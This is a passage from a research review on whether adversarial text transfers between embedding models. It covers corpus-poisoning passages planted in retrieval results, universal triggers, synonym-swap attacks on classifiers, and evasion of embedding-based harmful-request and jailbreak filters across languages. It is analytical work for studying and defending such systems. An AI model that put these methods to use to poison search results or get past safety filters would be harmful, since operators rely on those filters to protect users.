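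| Pair | Shared starting point | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever and Contriever-MS | Contriever's weights | further training on MS MARCO |
| MPNet (cosine) and MPNet (dot) | the same pre-trained encoder | training, pooling and similarity measure |
| E5 and Arctic | E5's weights | further training and pooling |

In each of the last two pairs, one model averages its token outputs and the other takes the output at the first position. The MPNet models also differ in how they compare texts. Neither difference prevents transfer when the models share their starting weights.

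Shared training data, by contrast, doesn't seem to be enough for passages to transfer. All the models except Contriever were trained on MS MARCO, and the attacks used MS MARCO queries. Yet the passages did not work across all eight of those models, so they probably don't exploit something that any model learns from this dataset. Contriever is also in one of the pairs that do transfer. Similarly, embedding models built from the same T5 network tended to share sticky tokens.

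Transfer was weaker still when the passages targeted queries of every kind. One reason may be that even ideally placed vectors reach the top ten for only 1.3% of queries on MiniLM (last column), so a passage optimised on another model could hardly achieve a noticeable success rate there. The topic tests allow higher success rates, so they are better evidence of which model pairs allow transfer.

### Dot products and long vectors

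Ben-Tov and Sharif link a model's weakness to its similarity measure and to how its embeddings are distributed. These factors mainly describe how a model responds to passages optimised on it, not which other models' passages will work on it.

When a model scores passages by dot product, an attacker can also raise a passage's score by lengthening its vector. This works for every query whose vector is within 90 degrees of the passage's, whereas cosine similarity ignores length.

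Li and colleagues found that Contriever's vectors for adversarial passages had an average length of 8.51, against 1.69 for ordinary passages. Under dot-product scoring, if a genuine passage has a cosine of 0.60 with a query, a planted passage with a vector five times as long can match its score with a cosine of only 0.12. On Dragon+, a more resistant model, adversarial vectors were only 8% longer than ordinary ones, so the planted passage would need a cosine of about 0.56.

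Ben-Tov and Sharif's test of a defence also suggests that most of Contriever-MS's weakness comes from vector length. They filtered out passages with longer vectors than any genuine passage, and added a penalty on vector length to the search so that their passages could get through. Ten such passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of topic queries after filtering, whereas ordinary GASLITE passages had reached it for 99.9% without the filter. The penalty may not have been ideally tuned, so this drop may overstate the role of length. Scaling embeddings to length 1 before passing them to a classifier removes this weakness, so Contriever's poor record in search is weak evidence about classifiers built on its normalised vectors.

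The broader claim that dot-product models are weaker depends heavily on the two Contriever models. With one passage per topic, the other two dot-product models average 27%, close to the 26% average for the five cosine models. The two MPNet models support the claim somewhat better, at 24.7% with the dot product and 5.0% with cosine similarity, but they also differ in pooling and training.

### Embeddings concentrated in one region

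The cosine models also differ greatly from one another. Ben-Tov and Sharif relate this to anisotropy, the concentration of embeddings in one region. They find that models on which random texts have a high average similarity tend to be easier to attack. By the identity for the mean norm, these are the models whose mean embedding has a large norm.

The mean norms measured by Ren and colleagues help explain why. On E5, a vector along the mean direction has an average similarity of about 0.83 to other texts. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's two E5 examples, the highest-ranked genuine passages have similarities between 0.85 and 0.91, so a passage near the mean direction is already close to competing for many different queries. On MiniLM, a vector along the mean direction has an average similarity of only 0.19. Even passages that contained the query itself, with an average similarity of 0.62, reached the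 top ten for only a third of queries. One MiniLM passage can't get close to many unrelated queries at once, so covering them all takes many more passages.

Arctic fits this account less well. In the single-query test, the average similarity between a query and an unrelated statement was 0.69 on E5, 0.40 on GTR-T5 and 0.17 on Arctic, yet Arctic was the easiest of the cosine models to attack. Its queries may be more concentrated than its embeddings as a whole, and an attacker only has to cover the queries. Still, one exception matters when only five cosine models were tested, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open whether concentration makes a model easier to attack.

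Architecture alone gave no clear protection. Ten passages per topic succeeded for 43% of queries on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which is built from a decoder language model, and for 20% on Stella, a 1.5-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2. In both cases the passages were optimised against the same model they were tested on, so these figures don't contradict the weak transfer between models.

A model whose embeddings lie close together can still be hard to attack with passages optimised on another model. In E5, unrelated texts have a high similarity to a query, but so do millions of genuine passages. A transferred passage still has to be closer to the queries than those genuine passages are.

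### Short prefixes for a single query

Transfer looks much stronger in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which set an easier goal. They searched for a separate ten-token prefix for each of 100 FiQA queries, using only the vectors that a model returns, not its gradients. An attack succeeded if a planted text with this prefix reached the top five results for its one query. Without a prefix, the text was never retrieved.

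Prefixes found on one of the Qwen embedding models worked well on the others, but those from the smallest, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, succeeded for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Prefixes found on OpenAI's model transferred much better, succeeding for an average of 74% of queries across the eight models and for more than 60% on every model except Contriever.

Contriever, the most vulnerable target in the other experiments, was the most resistant to prefixes from OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues ranked by cosine similarity, so long vectors gave no advantage. This is another reason not to assume that Contriever is weak in every test.

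With a single query, however, a sequence can succeed on many models just by resembling the query. In an example that Chang and colleagues print, most of the prefix consists of subject words from the question. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested single queries without any search by appending the query itself to an unrelated statement. The resulting text reached the top ten for between 31% and 96% of queries across the nine models, with an average of 56%. The datasets and cut-offs differ, so 56% and 74% are not directly comparable. But a transfer test for single queries needs this control, because copying the query doesn't depend on any source model.

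Copying sample queries into a passage rarely works when the target is a whole topic. With one passage per topic, these passages reached the top ten for 16% of unseen queries on Contriever and for none on the other eight models. Success across a topic therefore requires something that the optimisation found, which transfers poorly between models.

It is less clear why prefixes optimised on OpenAI's model transferred so well. When Chang and colleagues moved these prefixes later in the text, they almost stopped working on that model, while most other models were less affected by such moves. Perhaps a model that is sensitive to token order forces the search toward sequences that also work better on other models, but Chang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

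### Wording that survives the search

A related experiment, which the three researchers behind the seven-model test ran with one more colleague, shows that shared wording can easily be mistaken for adversarial transfer. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) compares a HotFlip-style search with a new method that changes the embeddings of a document's tokens and then converts them back into text. Both methods were used to alter documents that a model called SimLM had ranked first, so that they would be useless to a reader but keep nearly the same embedding. The researchers tested the altered documents on four other ranking models.

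Documents from the new method transferred better than those from the HotFlip-style search on most of the six datasets. Li and colleagues think this is because the new documents resemble natural text more closely. On one dataset, their perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model can predict more easily, was 189, compared with 6,033 for the HotFlip documents.

The best transfer came from a control that replaced 30% of each document's tokens at random, with no optimisation. On the same dataset, these documents had a perplexity of 1,638, so they were much less natural than those from the new method. They presumably transferred because they kept most of the relevant text. The same explanation may apply to the new method, whose documents kept more of the original wording than the HotFlip documents did on five of the six datasets. The new method's documents were also more natural,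 but the random control suggests that overlap with the original matters more.

The measure of success was also lenient on datasets with many relevant documents per query, because an altered document only had to outrank the lowest-placed relevant one. On a dataset with an average of 95 relevant documents per query, even documents made by adding random noise succeeded 74% of the time on SimLM. On Natural Questions, which has about one relevant document per query, they succeeded 6% of the time.

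Only one of the four targets, DPR, compares a single vector for the query with a single vector for the document. The attacks almost always did worse on DPR than on two of the other targets, so the experiment offers little evidence that optimised text transfers well between embedding models.

### Why long sequences travel worse than single words

Some single words found on a small T5 encoder seriously weakened classifiers on much larger models, but 50 passages optimised on one search model usually had no measurable effect on another. The difference may come partly from the sequences themselves and partly from how the experiments measure success.

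A search over longer sequences has far more candidates, so it can find combinations that work only because of small, accidental features of the source model's weights. Liang and colleagues' search for single words on T5 had about half a million options, counting repeats, while BERT's vocabulary allows about 10²²⁴ possible passages of 50 tokens. A single word has to work on its own, and its effect is more likely to depend on a meaning that other models also represent.

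Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas attribute the poor transfer to the attack's strong reliance on the source model's gradients and to differences between the models' token vectors. Chang and colleagues' search used no gradients, but its results also transferred weakly from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to OpenAI's model, which suggests that gradients are not essential to the problem. Optimising a passage closely for one model, by any method, may be enough to make it transfer poorly.

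One could test whether a passage overfits to the source model by measuring its similarity to the queries on a second model throughout the search. If it does, this similarity should rise at first and then level off or fall while the score on the source model keeps improving. Li and colleagues recorded results every 1,000 steps, up to 20,000, but only on the source model.

Longer sequences are also more likely to change when they are written out as text and tokenized again. Guo and colleagues found that 2% of tokens changed this way in their attack. At that rate, if the changes are independent, only 36% of 50-token passages stay intact. This can weaken an attack even on the source model. In a test on E5, GASLITE's success on the queries used in the search fell from 85% to 74% when Ben-Tov and Sharif turned off the check that discards candidates whose tokens would change.

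Tokenisation can't be the main obstacle in the seven-model test. Contriever, Contriever-ms, TAS-B and Dragon+ all use BERT's vocabulary, yet transfer among them never exceeds 0.2% outside the Contriever pair. Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages are designed to survive re-tokenising, but they still transferred mainly within model families.

The search experiments also have a narrower goal. A passage that moves halfway toward the queries in the target's embedding space may never reach the top results. On GTR-T5, for example, the older attack raised the average similarity between passage and query from 0.40 to 0.71, while GASLITE raised it to 0.96. The older attack achieved more than half of GASLITE's gain but put the passage in the top ten for only 27% of queries. A classifier can go wrong after a much smaller movement, and in many more directions. AUC also reflects partial damage, but a top-20 test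 counts a passage ranked 21st as a complete failure.

Passages that score 0.0 in the transfer table may therefore still shift the target model's embeddings considerably. To compare the two kinds of attack directly, one could append the optimised passages to ordinary texts and measure the AUC of classifiers on the source and target models, using 50 random tokens as a control. The passages might harm the classifiers more than one would expect from their search results.

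Selective reporting is a less convincing explanation. Liang and colleagues may have reported only the words that worked best on the target, which would exaggerate transfer. But the search experiments use a similarly lenient measure, because a query counts if just one of 50 passages succeeds. Even so, the best of 168 combinations reached only 8.9%.

### Searching on several models at once

If passages fail to transfer because they fit one model too closely, optimising them on several models might help. The search would accept a token only if it raised the average similarity across all the source models, so a passage could no longer depend on the quirks of one. This is simple when the models share a tokenizer, because the attacker can add up the gradient estimates for each candidate token and test the best ones on every model. If the tokenizers differ, the search has to compare candidates as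 text.

Li and colleagues, Ben-Tov and Sharif, and Chang and colleagues all optimised on one source model at a time. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not design GASLITE for transfer, which they left to future work. In a related field, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* reports that images optimised against several models at once had little or no effect on other models, except in two settings.

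A useful test for embedding models would leave a whole model family out of the search and then try the passages on that family. If the source models included E5 and the resulting passages worked on Arctic, that could be the transfer between related models that a single source already achieves. Success on a model with different starting weights, such as GTR-T5, would be much stronger evidence that searching on several models helps.

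## Which design differences block transfer between text classifiers

Developers of older text classifiers usually trained the whole network on the labelled task (end-to-end training), not just a small classifier on fixed vectors. Those networks were small enough for researchers to build dozens and change one design choice at a time, which apparently nobody has done with embedding models.

In the largest comparison of how design differences affect the transfer of attacks between text classifiers, how a model splits text into tokens mattered most and the number of layers mattered least. But much of the transfer seems to have been due to training data that the classifiers shared, so only some of the findings apply to embedding-based classifiers.

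### Sixty-three classifiers

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 classifiers. Most were convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect short patterns of neighbouring words, or LSTMs, which process a text in order and carry a memory forward. Some LSTMs ran in both directions. The CNNs and LSTMs had one to six layers and took words, characters or both as input. The word models started from random word vectors or one of three published sets. The models that took both used ELMo, a pre-trained language model. The other three classifiers were BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, which split text into word pieces.

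The classifiers either sorted AG News articles into four topics or labeled film reviews as positive or negative. The two attacks, PWWS and GA, replaced words in each text with dictionary synonyms until the classifier made a mistake, rather than appending a universal sequence. Neither uses gradients. PWWS makes its replacements greedily, and GA keeps a population of altered texts and recombines them.

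For each source model, Yuan and colleagues took 500 altered texts that had fooled it and counted how many also fooled the target model. Some targets are easy to fool whatever the source, so they also trained a second version of each target, with the same architecture but a different random initialization, and used the transfer rate between the two versions as a baseline. For example, if 45% of texts transfer from the second version and 30% transfer from a source with a different architecture, the change of architecture lowers the transfer rate by 15 percentage points.

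The table gives the average cost of each change in percentage points.

| What differs | AG News, PWWS | Film reviews, PWWS | AG News, GA | Film reviews, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Yuan and colleagues stress that the four design factors rank in the same order in every column, but the sizes of the effects are just as important. Under GA, even a change of tokenisation reduces transfer by less than five points, so the choice of attack matters more than any of the four factors.

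The study's comparison of tokenisation is mostly between words and characters. Only the BERT family uses word pieces, and it also differs from the other models in architecture and pre-training. The study therefore doesn't measure the effect of replacing one word-piece vocabulary with another, which is the difference between T5 and Qwen2.

### Words that every model loses

The full results for one source model, a two-layer word-level LSTM, show how tokenisation and architecture interact. PWWS altered AG News texts to attack this LSTM, and the table gives the share of those texts that fooled other models.

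| Target | Share fooled |
|---|---|
| Most two-directional LSTMs on words | 41–48% |
| CNNs on words | 30–36% |
| Two-directional LSTMs on characters | 20–24% |
| CNNs on characters | 21–23% |
| BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT | 12–19% |

Among the word models, a similar architecture helps by about ten points. Among the character models it doesn't help at all.

Adversarial examples may transfer well between word models partly because a rare synonym deletes the same informative word in all of them. In an example in the paper's appendix, Yuan and colleagues replaced the word "Storage" in a headline with eight alternatives and recorded how far each one shifted the predictions. In each of the 12 single-layer word models, five of the eight had the same effect to two decimals, probably because none of the five was in the models' dictionary and all of them became the same "unknown" token. A character model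 still processes the new spelling.

In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) described an earlier attack, DeepWordBug, which deliberately turned the words that mattered most to a classifier into unknown words by misspelling them, with up to 30 edits per text. They tested the altered texts on four LSTMs, which ran in one or both directions and used random or published word vectors. Texts made for one model cut the accuracy of the others from about 90% to between 20% and 50%. Edits at random positions reportedly lowered the accuracy of a word LSTM by only 1.2 points on AG News. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with the length of the texts, which average 41 words, because 30 edits would misspell most of the words.

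Models that use word pieces have hardly any unknown words, so unknown words contribute little to transfer between current embedding models. Some of the effect that Yuan and colleagues attribute to tokenisation is therefore probably absent from these models too.

### BERT as source and as target

Transfer also depends on direction. The next table shows average transfer rates, in per cent, for PWWS attacks on AG News, with source models in rows and target models in columns. "BERT" stands for all three models in that family.

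| Source | LSTM | Two-directional LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Two-directional LSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Texts that fool an LSTM also fool a BERT model 19% of the time, while texts that fool a BERT model also fool an LSTM 36% of the time. According to Yuan and colleagues, BERT models rely on more of the words in a text, so changing a few affects their predictions less.

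The selection of texts probably adds to the gap. The transfer test includes only texts that fooled the source model, and a robust source is fooled only by heavily altered texts or texts it already came close to misclassifying. Both kinds should fool other models too. In a separate test that limited changes to 30% of the words, PWWS succeeded on 64% of texts against LSTMs and 33% against the BERT family. If this pattern holds for embedding models, Liang and colleagues tested the harder direction, from small encoders to large models with far more pre-training.

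Architecture seems to matter much less in the results of Guo and colleagues (2021). Their search adjusts a table of probabilities, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token. It uses a smooth approximation of random sampling so that gradients can be computed for the table, and penalties discourage unnatural wording and changes of meaning. Texts drawn from tables fitted to GPT-2, a decoder, cut accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 8.8% for BERT, from 94.7% to 7.5% for ALBERT and from 94.7% to 10.7% for RoBERTa. But these figures depend on repeated draws, 107 per text on average for BERT. If that average includes the failures, the 8.8% of texts on which the attack still failed after the maximum of 1,000 draws account for 88 of the 107, and a successful attack took about 20 draws. The models therefore share weaknesses, but a single altered text would often have failed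 to exploit them.

### Choosing several source models

Yuan and colleagues also attacked several models at once, using a genetic algorithm to choose which ones to combine. To score a candidate set, the algorithm finds the member whose texts transfer best to each target in the pool, counting only the weaker of the two attacks, and averages these transfer rates over all targets.

If attacks built on model A fool target X 40% of the time and target Y 20%, and attacks built on model B fool them 25% and 35% of the time, the pair's score is the average of the higher rate for each target, (40 + 35)/2 = 37.5. Pairing A with a near copy of itself scores 30, so the algorithm favours models that cover different targets. It merges two high-scoring sets, draws a new set of the required size from the result, sometimes swaps in an outside model, and repeats. The final attack tries to fool the averaged output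 of the chosen models.

Texts made by attacking several models jointly transferred better than those made from single models, and in some cases better than those made from the target's twin. Adding more than six models helped little. For both datasets and both attacks, the six-model set chosen by the algorithm included RoBERTa but neither BERT nor ALBERT. One weakness of the algorithm's score is that it predicts the success of a joint attack from what each model achieves alone.

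Searching for triggers on two copies of the same model design can improve transfer to other models. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers that make a reading-comprehension model give a chosen answer, and tested them on three other models. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, triggers from one model worked 46% of the time on that model and 15% on the others, on average. Triggers from a joint search on two copies with different random starts worked 39% of the time on the first copy and 21% on the others. One would expect this pattern if single-model searches overfit.

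### Words that mark a label

All 63 classifiers for a task learned from the same labelled texts. If "toilet" happens to occur only in negative film reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones, any classifier may learn to treat the two synonyms as evidence for opposite labels. Swapping one word for the other then misleads models of every design, because the flaw comes from their shared training data. Yuan and colleagues found this pair of words.

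They measured the extent of such accidents. First, they derived replacement rules from the six-model ensemble by averaging, over the training texts, how much each synonym swap lowered the ensemble's score for the correct label. These rules can be applied to any text without querying the target. They derived a second set of rules without a model, by counting how much more often each word occurs with one label than chance would predict. The table gives the share of texts that fooled the targets when the rules could change up to 30% of the words.

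| Targets | Rules from the ensemble | Rules from counting |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| AG News, BERT family | 33.0% | 19.7% |
| Film reviews, all 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Film reviews, BERT family | 58.3% | 45.1% |

Counting achieves 90% of the effect of the ensemble's rules on film reviews and 57% on AG News. Accidental correlations between words and labels in the training data therefore seem to explain most of the transfer on film reviews and about half on AG News. However, the comparison lacks a control with random synonyms. Replacing nearly a third of the words in a short review could mislead a classifier whichever synonyms the attacker picks, so these percentages may overstate the role of the training data.

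The same contrast appears between two tasks in Wallace and colleagues' work on universal triggers. On sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, single words transferred almost perfectly, and no search was needed to find them. Three words from the top of a count of word–label associations each cut one model's accuracy on a class of pairs from 89% to below 4%. In reading comprehension, tokens chosen by counting barely beat a simple baseline, and transfer was patchy. Transfer was therefore more complete on the task where the shared data explained the triggers.

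In a small experiment in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) added three frequent words from negative film reviews to positive ones, which cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 91% to 38%. A trigger found by gradient search cut it to 9%, so words chosen by simple counting produced almost two thirds of the trigger's effect. They tested only one classifier, but a transfer test could easily include such words as a second control alongside random tokens.

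### Newer classifiers

These results come mostly from networks that few people would build today. Newer studies include larger models, but none varies design factors one at a time.

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic text, using either human comments from Jigsaw or machine-written statements about minorities from ToxiGen. They replaced words in the texts with a gradient-guided attack, then tested the altered texts that succeeded on Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of texts that Llama Guard 2 judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it.

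| Source model | Training data | All texts | Toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Jigsaw | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa | Jigsaw | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| BERT | ToxiGen | 14.6% | 42.2% |
| RoBERTa | ToxiGen | 8.3% | 30.8% |

Direct attacks on Llama Guard 2 succeeded 80% of the time on ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's results don't support their conclusion that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the architecture. Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw comments before the attack, so its performance could get worse on at most about 40 toxic texts. On both datasets, texts crafted against BERT transferred about 1.7 times as often as those crafted against RoBERTa, so the source model also matters. Because the experiment had only one target, it can't show how much the target's architecture contributes.

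The last column matters most to the operator of a filter, and 42% is substantial. Again, there is no control with random replacements, and some replacements may have removed what made the text toxic.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, retested the replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues and compared them with a new ensemble attack. The new attack swaps synonyms in each text and keeps the versions whose close variants also fool the ensemble. The targets included three now-outdated chatbot models used as classifiers. An attack counts as successful if any of ten versions of a text fools the target.

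| Target | AG News, rules | AG News, new attack | Yelp reviews, rules | Yelp reviews, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 22.4% | 58.8% | 42.7% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.8% | 38.7% | 12.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4% | 41.6% | 22.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.6% | 32.3% | 14.5% | 64.4% |

The three larger models classified only 75–82% of AG News correctly, against about 90% for the trained classifiers, so they were apparently prompted rather than trained on the labelled texts. If so, chance patterns in the labelled data can't explain why they fail. On Yelp, the rules lose most of their effect on these models while the new attack stays mostly effective, as one would expect if the rules depend more on label words. On AG News, however, the new attack loses more than the rules do. With ten attempts per text and no random synonyms for comparison, it's also unclear how many of these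 failures random rewording would have caused.

The newer work confirms that heavily pre-trained targets are harder to fool with attacks built on other models. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), which concerns poisoned training data, also found that BERT-style models are good surrogates for one another, while LSTMs are less good surrogates for them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a barrier between encoder and decoder classifiers. It suggests tokenisation as a possible cause, because 20 encoder tokens become about 35 in the decoder, but does not test this.

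### Label words or the embedding model

Of the four factors, the small effect of depth best matches the results for embedding models, where some words found on a small T5 encoder still worked on models with 7 billion parameters. But the comparison is weak because the classifiers tested had only one to six layers. The effect of tokenisation applies least to embedding models. Four of the search models in Li and colleagues' test shared a vocabulary, but passages still failed to transfer between them unless the models also shared starting weights. Yuan and colleagues didn't test the effect of shared starting weights.

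The more serious difference is the role of the labelled data, which in an embedding-based classifier shape only the small classifier and not the embedding model. Liang and colleagues' search used no labels, but words that mark a label could still have entered their results, because the team trained the classifiers for all their targets on the same requests and may have selected the reported words afterwards. A word can also mark a label without occurring in the training data, as a grammatical term might if many of the harmless requests concern schoolwork.

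Guo and colleagues swapped film and Yelp reviews, but this can't separate the two explanations, because words of praise mark the same label in both datasets. Separating them requires two datasets for the same task in which different words mark the labels. For example, the harmless requests might be mostly about schoolwork in one and cooking in the other. A researcher would embed both datasets with the target model, train a classifier on each, and add tokens to the same new harmful texts. The outcome should depend on which explanation is correct.

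| Added tokens | Classifier trained on schoolwork data | Classifier trained on cooking data |
|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | small drop in AUC | small drop |
| Words that mark the harmless label in the schoolwork data, found by counting | large drop | small drop |
| Tokens that do harm through the embedding model | large drop | large drop |

The same test applies to the transferred sequence. Suppose both classifiers have an AUC of 0.86, control tokens lower it to 0.82, and the sequence lowers it to 0.60 on the first classifier and 0.78 on the second. The sequence then lowers the AUC by 0.22 more than the control tokens do on the first classifier, but by only 0.04 more on the second, so most of its effect comes from the labelled data.

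If a sequence causes a large drop on both classifiers, it may be making all texts look alike, or both classifiers may have learned to treat grammar as harmless because neither dataset contains harmful text about grammar. A third classifier on the same embeddings, trained for an unrelated task such as telling positive from negative reviews, would help distinguish these explanations. Its performance should also drop if the sequence makes all texts look alike, but probably not if the sequence only acts as a grammatical term.

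This would take far less compute than the comparison of 63 networks. The embedding model stays fixed, so the researcher can embed each text once and then fit hundreds of logistic regressions on different random halves of the data. The spread of their results would serve the same purpose as Yuan and colleagues' twins by showing how much the damage varies when only the training sample changes.

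## Whether the effect carries from one language to another

Nearly all measurements of transfer between embedding models use English texts, but Liang and colleagues conclude that their words work across languages. That conclusion can mean three things, and the evidence for each is very different. In the table, "host text" means the text that receives the tokens.

| Claim | What stays the same | What changes |
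|---|---|---|
| New host language | the embedding model and the sequence | the language of the host text |
| Foreign token | the embedding model and the host text | the language the inserted token comes from |
| New model language | the sequence | the embedding model, from one for English to one for, say, Chinese |

The claim that an adversarial sequence still works when added to text in a new language matters most to anyone who runs a multilingual filter. If it is true, an attacker can search for a sequence once in English and use it in every language the filter covers.

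### Four conversations in Chinese

Liang and colleagues base their conclusion on 12 pairs of conversations with commercial chatbots. Four pairs are in Chinese, three with DeepSeek and one with iFlytek's SparkDesk. In each Chinese pair, the chatbot refuses a request, then complies with a version that also makes it repeat in its answer a word from the searches.

Liang and colleagues don't know what filters these chatbots use, so the conversations don't directly test embedding-based classifiers. The word may also have affected the chatbot itself. DeepSeek, in one reply, and SparkDesk both worked the repeated word into their stories, as mockery in one and a curse in the other. The successful request in that DeepSeek pair also used different placeholder names for the characters, so the word was not the only change. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same request, and Liang and colleagues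 don't report how many times they tried each version.

Even if an embedding-based classifier did screen the replies, the host language and the embedding model would change together in the conversations, so a failure or a success could come from either change.

### The mean direction in ten languages

There is better, though indirect, evidence that a sequence can also work in texts of another language. If a sequence harms English texts by pulling their embeddings toward the mean direction, it could harm Chinese texts in the same way, provided their mean direction is similar. Ren and colleagues checked whether mean directions are similar across languages in one model, multilingual-e5-large-instruct. They embedded 10,000 sentences from each of ten language editions of Wikipedia (English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Portuguese). The cosine between the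 English mean embedding and the mean of all 100,000 sentences was 0.973, or an angle of 13.2 degrees.

English is one of the ten languages, so this partly compares English with itself. The ten-language mean is a weighted sum of the English mean and the mean of the other nine:

μ₁₀ = 0.1 μ_en + 0.9 μ₉

The published norms are 0.849 for μ_en and 0.843 for μ₁₀. Solving for μ₉ gives a cosine of 0.967 between English and the other nine languages, an angle of 14.8 degrees. The overlap therefore makes little difference.

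Ren and colleagues give no figures for pairs of languages, and an average over nine could hide an outlier. Their running totals largely rule that out. They added the languages one at a time and recorded the norm of the mean after each. It was 0.8497 for the first four languages, all European, and 0.8463 once they had added Chinese. Five times the new mean equals four times the old mean plus the Chinese mean. Squaring the length of each side gives

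(5 × 0.8463)² = (4 × 0.8497)² + 2 × (4 × 0.8497) × x + m²

where m is the norm of the Chinese mean and x is the average component of Chinese sentences along the mean direction of the four European languages. Since m is at most 1, x is at least 0.79. The same calculation gives at least 0.80 for each of the five languages added later, always measured against the languages before it. English sentences have an average component of 0.85 along their own mean direction, so none of these six languages is far from the rest.

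*Evaluating the Effect of Linguistic Relatedness on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a study of speech recognition, provides similar evidence from a second model. It used a small multilingual sentence model to compare the mean embeddings of transcripts in ten languages. The cosine similarities were high for most pairs of languages, though similar topics in the transcripts could also explain that.

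A mean direction shared across languages only describes where the texts' embeddings lie before a token is added. For the effect to transfer, the token must also shift the embedding of a Chinese text the way it shifts that of an English one. In a model that mixes information between positions, the surrounding words can change that shift. Ren and colleagues did not insert tokens or test a classifier in this part of their work.

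### Language offsets

An angle of 14.8 degrees also allows embeddings to differ by language. If a developer estimated the mean direction from English and projected it out of every vector, the mean embedding of the other nine languages would still have a norm of about 0.22.

In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured such offsets using translations. For each language, they subtracted the embedding of an English passage from that of its translation and averaged the result over 533,000 pairs. Both texts in a pair have the same content, so the average isolates what changes with the language. They then subtracted this offset from the stored document embeddings of a multilingual search engine.

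Jang and colleagues tested the correction with Chinese queries on a collection in 14 languages, computing the offsets relative to Chinese. It helped multilingual-e5-large, a close relative of the model Ren and colleagues probed, far more than BGE-M3, another multilingual encoder. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ranking score rose from 0.321 to 0.825 on multilingual-e5-large and from 0.824 to 0.831 on BGE-M3. Languages can therefore share most of their mean direction and still lie far enough apart to harm search results, and this distance varies from model to model.

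*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) suggests why a high cosine between means can mislead. In its study of 21 language models from five families, high-variance directions dominated some common measures of how much languages share, while information about a text's language lay largely in the remaining directions. Ren and colleagues' cosine has a similar weakness, because one large shared component accounts for most of it.

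For a logistic regression trained on English, an offset d adds the same amount, w·d, to the score of every text in the other language. This leaves the AUC within that language unchanged, but it can move many texts across the alarm threshold.

### English filters on translated texts, without an attack

In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) measured how well a filter built from English examples detects harmful requests in other languages. The filter stores the embeddings of 13,811 harmful English prompts and flags a message if its cosine similarity to the nearest one reaches a threshold. It uses no trained classifier. They translated the English test sets into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using two translation systems for each language. The table shows the filter's AUCs with BGE-M3 embeddings.

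| Test set | English | Lowest of six translations | Highest of six translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 0.829 | 0.765 | 0.806 |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 0.993 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 0.660 | 0.703 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 0.593 | 0.627 |

On the second test set, translation alone lowers the score by between 0.11 and 0.15. A researcher who added an English sequence to the translated prompts and compared the result with the English baseline would wrongly attribute that drop to the sequence.

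The low AUCs in the last two rows cause a different problem. Adding tokens to every text so that all texts look alike can lower the AUC only to 0.5. From 0.62, that is a drop of 0.12, hardly more than the margin of error on the 200 requests in JailbreakBench. The same margin makes it doubtful that the apparent benefit of translation on this test set is real. Liang and colleagues' trained classifiers reached 0.86 to 0.97 on the same dataset in English, so they would be much better for measuring an attack.

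Alanova and colleagues also compared three embedding models with false alarms limited to at most 1%. The table gives the share of harmful JailbreakBench requests that the filter caught.

| Embedding model | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 23% | 14–21% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 15% | 5–10% |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 19% | 6–16% |

The threshold for each language was set on separate validation prompts from the same collection as the first test set, so the false alarm rate on JailbreakBench may differ from 1%. On Aegis 2.0, all three models caught less than 8% of harmful prompts in every language, including English, so an attacker would have little need for an adversarial sequence there.

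Another of their results fits the idea of a language offset. On the first test set, apparently at one fixed threshold, the filter flagged 98% of harmful English prompts and 80% of harmless ones. For Arabic versions from one translation system, it flagged 70% and 29%, but the AUC fell only from 0.829 to 0.765. This would happen if translation made both harmful and harmless prompts less similar to the stored English ones.

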